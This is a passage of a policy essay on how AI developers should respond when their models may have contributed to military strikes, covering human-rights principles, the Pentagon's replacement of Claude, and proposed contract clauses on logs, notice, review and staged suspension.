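Under the Guiding Principles, a company should be ready to explain to outsiders how it deals with harm, particularly when the people affected raise concerns. If its work carries a risk of severe harm, it should report formally. Its reports should contain enough information for readers to judge whether it responded adequately to a particular case, without endangering the people affected or the company's staff, or breaking legitimate commercial confidentiality.

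By this standard, a general statement about responsible AI isn't enough after a strike like the one in Minab. The day 60 finding in the invented case would probably be adequate, even though it mostly describes what the developer couldn't establish. Refusing to comment would be inadequate unless the developer also explained why it couldn't say more and what it was doing to find out.

The Principles require a remedy only from a company that caused or contributed to the harm. Nobody has established what part, if any, Claude played at Minab, so nobody can yet show that Anthropic owes the families a remedy.

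A remedy can be an apology, compensation or a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. Compensation would be difficult here even for a willing company, because under US sanctions on Iran it would probably need a Treasury licence to pay anyone there. A developer can offer a guarantee more easily than most suppliers can. If its tests show that the model trusts outdated records, it can correct this in the next version and ask the integrator to check the old version.

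The Principles also call for an accessible, transparent process for complaining directly to the company, with a time frame for each stage announced in advance. An English-language form on a developer's website wouldn't be much use to a parent in Minab, so the developer would do better to accept files from groups that already collect testimony. It should acknowledge each file by a fixed date and reply in writing, even if only to say that the end user refused to cooperate. It shouldn't ask families to give up the right to sue in return.

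## When should a developer suspend or end the contract?

After an inquiry, a developer has to decide whether to keep supplying the model, often with little more than a rough probability that the model contributed to the operation and a customer that refused to answer. International standards on business and human rights provide a starting point, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 is the best public evidence of what happens when a military loses a model it relied on.

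### What the international standards ask of a supplier

Principle 19 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) covers companies whose products are linked to harm that someone else causes. A company should use any leverage it has over that party and, if it doesn't have enough, try to get more, for example by offering training or incentives, or by working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing the harm that leaving might do to people.

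The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change. If the company stays, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce the harm, and it should accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

Principle 19 also allows for relationships that are "crucial" to a company because they provide something essential that it can't reasonably get elsewhere. This would fit a factory with only one source of a vital part, but it hardly fits Anthropic, which lost the Pentagon as a customer and is still in business. It was mostly the Pentagon that depended on Anthropic. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. This dependence gave Anthropic unusual leverage, but it also gave the Pentagon a strong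 reason to find other suppliers.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes voluntary guidelines for multinational companies. According to OECD Watch's *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 25*, a company can continue a business relationship while it tries to reduce the harm, suspend it while it keeps trying, or end it as a last resort. Ending it is appropriate when those efforts have failed or aren't feasible, or when the harm is severe enough. The 2023 update added that a company should consult the people affected before it ends the relationship, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted. A developer can hardly consult families in a country its customer is bombing, but it could ask a monitoring group such as Airwars.

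The OECD's guidance on applying these guidelines to AI (OECD, 2026) recognises that some activities, such as government services, are hard to stop for operational, contractual or legal reasons. It advises companies in that position to draw up a plan for stopping, and suggests explaining the difficulty publicly. It also accepts that companies may need to keep some relationships in markets with few suppliers, which probably helps an integrator that depends on one model more than the developer that sells it. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that can't end a relationship should report this internally, keep monitoring, and revisit the decision later.

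Under the Principles, companies in conflict areas should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance. A company that supplies targeting software has taken a side in the conflict. Even companies that take no side affect a war by being there, according to a UN expert group quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Operating in conflict-affected contexts* (2022).

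*Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence in Russia and Ukraine*, by the campaign group B4Ukraine, advises companies to end business whose risks they can't reduce, and to assess the effects of leaving. *Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts* (2023), by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), also covers whether to remain or exit. A year later the UN's deputy human rights chief still told companies that there was "no one-size-fits-all solution", according to IHRB. Much of this advice suits companies with staff or premises in the country at war, and AI developers usually have neither there.

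### Is it a breach, or a lawful use the developer thinks is wrong?

If the customer agreed to a limit and crossed it, the developer can demand a correction and may have grounds to suspend or terminate the contract. But it needs evidence, which it will rarely have on a classified network. If the use was lawful and the contract allowed it, the developer can still object, decline new work or let the contract expire, but it shouldn't present its moral objection as a breach.

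Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was mostly about lawful uses. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* described the company's two limits as exceptions to its support for all lawful uses. Michael complained that Anthropic didn't want the Pentagon to "bulk-collect public information on people" with its model, SecurityWeek reported. Current law allows some such collection, so Anthropic could restrict it only by contract. The Pentagon replied that a vendor that limits lawful uses is interfering in the military's chain of command (Fortune (2026)).

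The Minab strike fits neither category well. An analyst who asks a model to summarise a file on a compound is doing intelligence work, which both Anthropic's old terms and "any lawful use" terms allow. If the strike that follows is unlawful, the developer could argue that the use fell outside the contract. The Pentagon would probably answer that the summary was lawful and the mistake came later. A developer that ends the contract only after a proven breach might therefore keep supplying the model after almost any disaster, so it also has to judge how bad the harm was and how the customer responded.

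### Five responses, from a warning to termination

A developer has several options between carrying on as normal and ending the contract. The table covers the case where the developer's direct customer is an integrator and the developer can't switch off the model remotely.

| Response | What the developer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Describe the problem and ask for a change by a set date | The integrator passes it on, and the end user acts |
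| Refusal of the next version | Withhold it | Nothing, unless the contract promises updates |
| Suspension of one service | Withdraw its engineers, custom training or support | The integrator blocks the model for a unit or task |
| Non-renewal | Let the contract expire | The integrator and end user remove their copies |
| Termination | Give notice, if it has grounds | The same removal, sooner |

A warning is easy to give, but the developer can't control how the integrator presents it to the end user. Mathews (2026) reports that Palantir was the main channel through which the Pentagon used Claude. When an Anthropic executive asked about the Maduro raid, a Palantir executive was alarmed and reported the conversation to the Pentagon, according to a senior defence official cited in Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*. A developer should therefore write a warning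 it would be happy for the end user to read, and send the end user a copy.

Refusing to supply the next version of a model is the strongest step a developer can take without anyone else's help. It works slowly, because the old model keeps running as before and the pressure builds only as rivals improve. Vincent reported that Michael himself worried about depending on a model that "hadn't kept up with the frontier". But if a flaw in the old version may have contributed to a strike, the developer should supply the corrected version and apply pressure some other way, because withholding it would leave the flaw in use.

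Microsoft could suspend one service because it ran the servers that the Israeli unit used. A developer outside a classified network can withdraw only its own people and their work. To cut off a single military command, it would need the integrator to block the model on that command's accounts. This should be easier now that Maven offers several models, since Palantir could remove one and leave the others. But having several models also makes suspension a weaker threat, because users can switch to another.

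**Non-renewal** suits a developer that thinks a lawful use is wrong, because it doesn't have to prove anything or accuse anyone. But the contract can take a long time to expire. Anthropic's two-year agreement with the Pentagon dated from July 2025, so a developer with the same contract dates that objected to a strike in February 2026 would have had to wait about 17 months.

Ending the contract makes sense when the harm is severe or repeated and the customer refuses to change. Copies of the model will stay on the customer's computers until someone deletes them. The developer can ask for written confirmation of the deletion, but it can't check an air-gapped network. The government may also resist, as Hegseth did when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude.

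In the invented case of the strike on the grain market, the developer put the chance that planners had used its model at 30 to 40 percent, and it found in tests that the model relied on outdated records. The developer should supply a corrected version, warn the integrator and the end user, and ask for a reply within, say, 90 days. If the end user ignores the warning and a similar strike follows, the developer could withdraw its support for targeting work and announce that it won't renew the contract. Ending the contract early would be hard to justify on that estimate alone, but much easier if the end user confirmed that planners had relied on the model and then refused to change anything.

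### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows how long it takes to replace a model and who replaces it. Because Anthropic didn't choose to leave, it doesn't show whether a customer changes its behaviour when a developer does.

Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which was already part of its military platforms (PBS). A memo of 6 March from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline from 27 August to 2 September. CBS News reported that the memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Davies could grant exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

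Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline again, to 29 September. The memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk", probably because Judge Lin had blocked the designation a week earlier.

The order took months to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own instructions on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense pointed out that software companies often build on each other's products, so contractors may not know which of their programs depend on Claude. Someone trying to find out whether a model contributed to an operation has the same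 problem.

The Pentagon missed its original August deadline, although Maven had switched by 10 September. Michael said that day that about a tenth of the classified work still had to move, and he expected to finish by the end of the month. Stan reported that Palantir's Shyam Sankar said on 11 October that the replacement was complete and had had no operational impact.

Sankar's claim about timing is believable because it fits Michael's account from a month earlier. His claim about the effect is harder to assess. Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models, and Sankar says this ability has driven its commercial growth. Michael, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. But the Pentagon had probably stopped taking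 new versions of Claude after February, so users may have been comparing a new model with an old one.

One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the gap on features missing from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of a loss and of little use in judging Maven.

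Sankar is probably right that no major operation stopped because Claude was unavailable. To judge whether the work got better or worse, an auditor would need the time staff spent on each target and the number of errors, both before and after the switch, as well as the number of exemptions Davies granted. The Pentagon has published none of these figures.

### Would a rival supply the same thing?

Developers can argue that if they end the contract, the military will buy another company's model, so leaving protects nobody. One could test this by checking how quickly the replacement arrived, how well it worked, and what terms it came with.

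The argument is largely right about speed. SecurityWeek reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms by March, although Michael said some still had to prepare their systems for classified work. Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok within months. The Pentagon's open-weight models, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, are even harder to withdraw, because the military could keep running them if the developer objected. Claude stayed in use during the transition, so planners may not have gone even a day without a language model.

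A developer that leaves may affect the terms its successor agrees to. As Anthropic's deadline approached, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). OpenAI then accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, but added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own staff (Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). The backlash would probably have been smaller if Anthropic hadn't just refused in public. Outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's limits work, though.

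The quality of the replacement could matter even more to the people near a target. Suppose staff assess 1,000 sites and wrongly list 5 percent of them as military targets when they use the developer's model. If the developer leaves and staff switch to a rival's model, they would wrongly list ten more sites at an error rate of 6 percent, or ten fewer at 4 percent. The developer could roughly estimate the difference by running both models on the same files built from public sources, much as Vals did with Claude and the Minab school.

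The argument that a competitor would take over the contract is a poor defence for staying, even when it's correct, because every supplier in a competitive market could use it. If all of them did, none would ever have to leave, however badly the customer behaved. But because it could be replaced, a developer shouldn't expect its departure to stop the operations it objects to.

### Does staying preserve influence?

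A developer that leaves can still criticise, but it can no longer fix its model, train users or argue for limits. The best evidence for staying would be a case where a military changed its conduct because a developer asked.

Anthropic had about as much influence as any developer could expect, because it had supplied US forces since June 2024 and for a long time had no competitor on their classified networks. It kept its two limits until February 2026, but said that, to the best of its knowledge, they had not affected a single mission. The limits may have discouraged some uses that were never proposed to the company, but there is no public sign that they changed an operation. The Pentagon's dependence on Claude did not protect the limits once it decided it wanted them gone.

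The next developer will have less leverage. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, and that his "number one idea is to get multiple models". The Principles suggest that a company can increase its leverage by working with others. Altman's comment shows that at least two developers wanted similar limits, but they negotiated separately, so the Pentagon could replace the one that refused.

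Palantir is a better example of what staying can achieve. After Minab, it added features to Maven that check for reasons to rule out a target. Nobody outside knows whether Palantir or the Pentagon proposed them, but Palantir couldn't have added them if it had left. Developers probably have more influence when they offer a safer product than when they ask for a say in how the military uses it.

If a developer stays in a contract to have influence, it should write down what it hopes to change and by when. If after a year it can't name anything it has changed, it is probably staying for other reasons.

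### Could an abrupt exit endanger soldiers or civilians?

Soldiers who lose a tool they rely on may make worse decisions until they learn to use a replacement. Microsoft asked for a pause in the blacklisting partly to avoid hampering soldiers, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon shared this worry, since it allowed six months and created exemptions. Anthropic also promised to work towards a smooth transition.

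No public report links a death or a failed mission to the phase-out of Claude. That is only weak evidence that leaving is safe, because Claude kept running for months and Anthropic couldn't have switched it off on the Pentagon's systems anyway. The danger would be greater if a developer ran the model on its own servers and cut off access in the middle of a war. To settle whether leaving is safe, investigators would need records of what went wrong while units were changing models.

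Suspending or ending the contract could help or harm civilians. If planners lose software that helps them list targets quickly, they may attack fewer places, or they may keep the same pace and check each place less carefully.

This argument conflicts with the replacement argument, because a developer can't easily claim both that a rival would immediately take its place and that its departure would leave soldiers in danger. Both can be partly true over different periods, since a rival can take over within months but not overnight. In March, Judge Lin wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon AI architect on the future of warfare*).

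The risk to soldiers justifies giving notice, but is a poor reason to stay indefinitely. The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude everywhere, and less time to remove it from Maven. Because several models are now available, six months' notice seems reasonable for most uses, with longer notice for systems such as missile defence, where a failure could kill many people.

### Does continuing make the supplier a participant?

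The UN advises banks that a company linked to an abuse can gradually start contributing to it, and the OECD's AI guidance makes a similar point. In one of its examples, a fictional company buys medical images from a firm whose workers are harmed by labelling them. If the company keeps buying and does nothing to reduce the risk, it may start contributing to the harm.

In another of the OECD's examples, a company sells software for monitoring workers to an employer with a bad record, which uses it to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because the intended use was likely to cause it, the product lacked adequate safeguards, and the buyer's record made the harm more likely. If a university buys the software for research but secretly uses it to monitor staff, the seller doesn't contribute, because it had no reason to expect this. A military customer that has hit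 protected sites several times with the help of a model would be more like the employer than the university.

Investigators deciding whether a developer has become a participant would need to know what it knew, when, and what it did next. No AI developer is publicly known to have had clear evidence that its model contributed to an unlawful strike and then carried on as before. Anthropic didn't know what part Claude had played at Minab, and the Pentagon was soon removing the model anyway. The closest case is Microsoft, which disabled some services for Unit 8200 but kept most of its business with the Israeli defence ministry.

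Continuing a contract doesn't in itself make a developer a participant in the harm. The OECD counts only substantial contributions, and a developer that warns the customer, corrects its model and gets answers is reducing the harm. The position changes when it keeps repeating the same warning, gets no reply, and still delivers new versions. To avoid this, the developer should set a deadline when it sends the first warning, after which it will suspend or end the contract if the customer hasn't answered. The more people the next mistake could kill, the sooner the deadline should be. After a strike as deadly as Minab, waiting 17 months for a contract to expire would be too long.

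## What should the contract settle before anything goes wrong?

A developer that waits until after a strike to ask for logs, answers or a way to end the contract has only the rights it negotiated when it signed. Most of these contracts are secret, but a lawsuit made parts of some public in 2026.

### What the released contracts contain

The Intercept brought that lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The outlet obtained more than 400 pages, which cover the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with the four developers and their later amendments.

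All four agreements contain the same information-sharing terms. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and what future ones may be able to do, comment on its plans for adopting AI, and join tabletop exercises that simulate real situations. They also forecast the risks of their next models so that the Pentagon can "avoid strategic surprise". In return, they may receive test data for military tasks, the Pentagon's plans for AI, and briefings on missions and threats.

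These exchanges are mostly about the future, so they wouldn't help a developer find out what happened in an operation that went wrong. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Her objection also applies after a strike and is a good reason to have an outsider read the logs.

OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 is the only released contract that covers a classified network. Its list of places where the company's engineers may work is open-ended, and the section the government blacked out is titled "System Oversight". The released xAI and Google papers have no such section. OpenAI may have negotiated something its rivals didn't, which would fit its claim to run its own safety systems, but the evidence for this is very weak so far because the government had not yet handed over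 the other companies' classified agreements.

Two other documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to keep its model's refusals to a minimum. The Pentagon and OpenAI said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such term. That may well be true, but even a draft suggests what the Pentagon wanted, and outsiders can't check the final version while the oversight section is blacked out.

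### What the Pentagon now requires

In a strategy memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). On that reading, the Pentagon would object to a filter that blocks a lawful request as much as to a clause that forbids it.

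Three other instructions in the memo affect what a developer can ask for:

- The Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of their public release, and treats this as a primary test when it buys. A developer that holds back a version to apply pressure could lose the next contract.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. A safeguard that exists only as Pentagon policy could therefore disappear quickly.
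- The Pentagon's AI office must measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions. So the department already plans to collect some usage records, though probably as totals.

Under these rules, Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026 that accepted "any lawful government purpose", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and got no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

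Google's agreement, as quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, states that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or for autonomous weapons and their choice of targets, without suitable human oversight. Contract lawyers normally write "shall not" to prohibit something. The oversight condition may also apply to both uses, which would allow domestic mass surveillance under human oversight. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the wording aspirational. He seems to be right about the wording, though nobody has published the full agreement.

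### The civilian version

The General Services Administration (GSA) wrote an AI clause for civilian purchases and revised it twice in 2026. The first draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's policies. The law firm Jenner & Block reported that GSA dropped both terms in June and limited the licence to the purposes in each contract.

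GSA issued the current version of its AI clause as a class deviation, which changes its purchasing rules without formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause took effect on 19 October and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. Contractors have seven days to report any change that makes the model much less safe, accurate or truthful. The government may run automated tests on the model and suspend it at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* adds that contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours, and that the clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms.

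All these reports go from the contractor to the government. Will describes no duty on the government to tell a contractor about harm.

The new definition of "government usage context" could make an inquiry harder. It covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or what it is doing. A bill showing a jump in requests on the night of a police raid would almost certainly qualify. The definition is presumably meant to restrict what companies do with such records, so a developer that examined them after a disputed raid might break its contract. Microsoft relied on this kind of record in its second review of its Israeli customer. A developer selling to a civilian agency should ask for written permission to keep usage records and use them in an inquiry.

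GSA also narrowed the flow-down. The June draft covered developers that had no contract with the government, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The October version covers only subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia had urged. A developer that hands over its model and never sees the data, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, would probably have no obligations under such a clause.

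### How far does a developer's limit reach?

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. If a developer's contract with an integrator forbids mass surveillance, but the integrator's contract with an agency permits any lawful use, the agency does not breach its contract by running a lawful search that the developer would call mass surveillance.

The agency hasn't broken any promise. The integrator has broken its promise to the developer, but blocking the search would have broken its promise to the agency. The developer can sue the integrator or stop supplying it, but the agency can keep using its copy of the model either way. The limit binds the agency only if the integrator also wrote it into the government contract, and Hegseth has now told Pentagon buyers in a memo not to accept that.

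How the government buys the model also matters. Tillipman describes the main ways it can do so in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026).

| How the government buys | Whose terms apply by default | Effect on a developer's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial purchase | The vendor's standard terms | They hold unless the vendor agrees to drop them |
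| Upgrade to an existing software licence | The original licence | The vendor's terms usually hold |
| Order under a GSA master agreement | Whatever GSA negotiated | A single agency generally can't override them, but GSA's new clause can |
| Negotiated procurement | Terms written for that purchase | Depends on bargaining |
| Other transaction, such as the July 2025 awards | Only what the parties wrote | Depends entirely on bargaining |

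The first row explains why Tillipman says vendors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. It helps less at the Pentagon, which can refuse to buy from any company that won't accept its wording.

The type of contract also determines what happens after a breach. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute with the Pentagon must keep working until the dispute is over, and if it stops, it has probably breached the contract (Trope, *When Deft Hands Are Needed*). The usual remedy is money, paid months or years later. This is almost no use to a developer whose model helped choose the wrong building, because the developer may have lost no money. A subcontractor normally can't bring the claim and has to persuade the main contractor to do it. An "other transaction" has no default dispute process, so a developer gets one only if it asks.

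OpenAI's contract shows how much depends on the wording of a limit. After a public backlash, the company announced on 2 March that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Tillipman notes that "intentionally" leaves room to argue about information on Americans that turns up during another task. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. That promise is much easier to check, because an investigator needs only a list of accounts rather than a legal opinion about each search.

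### Terms that would fit alongside "any lawful use"

A developer can accept "any lawful use" and still ask for terms about records, notice and questions, because these don't stop the military from doing anything lawful. The table gives suggested wording for six clauses and compares them with what foreign buyers of American weapons already accept under US end-use monitoring.

| Clause | Suggested wording | Precedent in arms sales |
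|---|---|---|
| Retention | Whoever runs the model keeps the logs for two years, and longer if an inquiry opens | Partial: in war zones, buyers may count their own stock and send in the records |
| Notice | Within 30 days of opening an inquiry into civilian deaths, the end user tells the developer's cleared contact whether staff used the model, which version, and for what kind of task | Yes: buyers report incidents and the firing of certain missiles |
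| Review | An inspector general, or a cleared reviewer whom both sides chose at signing, may read the logs and rerun the model | Yes: buyers accept inspections, including special ones after a suspected breach |
| Questions | A written question through the agreed channel is not an objection, and nobody may penalise the developer for it | None: the US government asks as of right |
| Flow-down | The integrator repeats these terms in its contract with the end user, and records which model answered each request | Partial: buyers need American consent to pass weapons on |
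| Staged suspension | A warning, then an end to custom work, then a block for one unit or task, then withdrawal with six months' notice | Yes: the United States can suspend or revoke a licence |

The precedents show that armed forces can accept such terms, but not that the Pentagon would accept them from a supplier, because in arms sales it is usually the one asking the questions.

Tillipman objects more broadly that companies negotiate these contracts in private, often under pressure, and she thinks Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance and targeting. She is probably right about limits on use, but rules on how long to keep a log suit a contract better, and lawmakers could later copy them into a statute.

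### Records and notice

In every case where reporters, researchers or a whistleblower revealed the use of a language model, logs kept for two years would still have existed when the use became public. The longest delay was about 18 months, for Google's help with drone footage. Two years would not have been enough for the 2019 attack near Barisha, where Maven's part took more than six years to become public.

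A retention clause would have preserved any request to Claude that mentioned the Minab compound, including requests from before the war. The Pentagon may well have kept logs of these requests anyway, but nobody outside it knows.

The government's main objection is that a large store of prompts would show a foreign spy what analysts were looking for and what they didn't know. That is a good reason to keep the store on the classified network and give the developer only a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, but not to delete the logs, since the network already holds the intelligence reports the prompts refer to.

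The notice clause takes effect when the military opens an inquiry, so nobody has to decide first whether the strike was lawful. If the clause had been in force after Minab, Anthropic's cleared contact would probably have heard by April whether staff had used Claude on the site. In June, Amodei told Bloomberg that he didn't know. With the clause, he might have known but been unable to say so. The public would have learned no more, but Anthropic could have started looking for a flaw in the model months earlier.

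Officials could object that a notice would show a supplier which tools the planners rely on, and that it could leak or end up in a lawsuit. But the July 2025 agreements already allow briefings on missions and threats, so the Pentagon has accepted that some company staff may hear sensitive information. A notice of three facts would reveal less than most briefings. The lawsuit risk is real, although US courts have so far strongly protected military suppliers and the government against suits by victims of strikes.

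A notice requirement works only if someone enforces the deadline. GSA's 72-hour rule comes with the threat of losing the contract, but a developer has no similar threat to make. The clause could instead let the developer ask for the review if no notice arrives in time.

### Who reads the logs?

In the invented case of the strike on a grain market, the developer appointed a retired judge as reviewer, and the end user refused to give the judge access. If both sides had picked a reviewer when they signed the contract, the end user would already have agreed to give that person access.

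After Italy's intelligence services refused Paragon's check, a parliamentary committee could still question them in secret. If the contract had provided for a reviewer like the committee, Paragon would have gotten an answer without access to Italy's records.

In the United States, an inspector general is the obvious choice to review a contested operation, but a contract can't order one to open a review, because inspectors general choose their own work. The parties can only commit to keeping the records and cooperating. The contract therefore needs to name a second reviewer, such as a former official with a current clearance.

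The Pentagon would probably say that it already investigates its own strikes, and that a second inquiry could interfere with witnesses and expose targeting methods to one more person. The concern about witnesses is convincing for interviews, which can wait until the official inquiry ends, but less convincing for logs, since reading a copy doesn't interfere with anyone. A person with clearance to read secret files would reveal very little about targeting methods by reporting only whether staff used the model, whether it affected the decision and whether it was at fault.

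### Asking without a penalty

If the contract had included a clause on questions, the Anthropic executive who contacted Palantir after the Maduro raid would have sent a short form, and Palantir would have had to pass it on unchanged. Michael could still have complained about Anthropic's limits and refusals, but he would have found it harder to call the question hostile after the Pentagon had agreed in writing that such questions weren't.

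The clause should rule out a lower contractor rating as well as a cancelled contract. The Pentagon's contracting staff rate each contractor at least once a year, and officials consult the ratings when they award new work. Trope notes that the public can't obtain the ratings under the Freedom of Information Act. A supplier that annoyed someone could therefore be marked down without outsiders seeing why.

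The contract couldn't take away a defence secretary's legal power to exclude a supplier. But a court reviewing the written finding that section 4713 requires could ask whether using the agreed channel for questions would have been a less intrusive measure.

Officials might object that a supplier could send dozens of questions, each taking an officer's time and hinting at disapproval. A yearly limit on questions would reduce the time spent. To address the hint of disapproval, the clause should allow "we can't answer" as a complete reply, so that the developer has no refusal to protest. This makes the right to ask weak, but even a record of unanswered questions would be useful to Congress.

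### Passing the terms through an integrator

The Israeli military used OpenAI's models through Azure, and the Associated Press revealed this 11 months after use peaked. A flow-down clause could have required Microsoft to tell OpenAI each quarter which armed forces and police bodies used its models, and roughly how much. OpenAI would then have known about the surge long before reporters did. Microsoft would have objected that its customer list is confidential, and might have agreed to give only the type of customer and the region.

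Small integrators have a different problem because they can't negotiate their AI suppliers' terms. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company selling software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. GSA's first draft would have required the company to vouch for its AI supplier while using that supplier on click-through terms. But this lack of bargaining power helps a developer that wants flow-down, because it can put the clause in its standard terms and every small integrator will have to accept it.

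An integrator like Palantir can refuse these terms, and so can the government. Officials would object that a company they never chose was writing terms into their contract, and under GSA's rules the new clause overrides any vendor term that conflicts with it. A developer therefore needs both the integrator and the government to sign. This approach doesn't work for open-weight models, whose developers may have no contract with anyone in the chain.

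### Suspending in stages

The Pentagon's strongest complaint about Anthropic was that the military might lose Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic couldn't have switched it off, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but these were only assurances. A staged clause requiring at least six months' written notice before anyone could withdraw the model would have helped both sides. It might not have prevented the blacklisting, because the two still disagreed about autonomous weapons and surveillance, but it would have made Michael's argument about operational risk much weaker.

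The developer should be able to block a unit or leave the contract early only after the reviewer finds that the model contributed to serious harm and the end user misses a deadline to fix the problem. These conditions keep the developer from judging the operation itself or having a veto over it. The developer could still end its custom work sooner, since that affects only its own staff.

Officials could object that even a slow withdrawal punishes units that did nothing wrong, and that the developer might time it for political effect. Blocking a single unit or task answers the first objection better than a full exit. The contract has to list this right, because a contractor that stops work during a dispute is probably in breach under ordinary procurement rules. Tillipman reports that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to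 stop using it before a replacement was ready. The government might do the same to any developer during a war, whatever the contract provides.

GSA gives the government a much simpler power to suspend a model whenever it likes. Its June draft also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer could ask for the right to end the contract by the same procedure. The worst outcome would be to sign that right away, as Google and Amazon reportedly did for Israel's Nimbus project.

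A developer that asks for these clauses may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the government wanted. But in July 2025 the Pentagon put the same information-sharing terms into its agreements with all four companies. It could add a retention or notice clause in the same way, so that no developer would lose a contract by asking for one.
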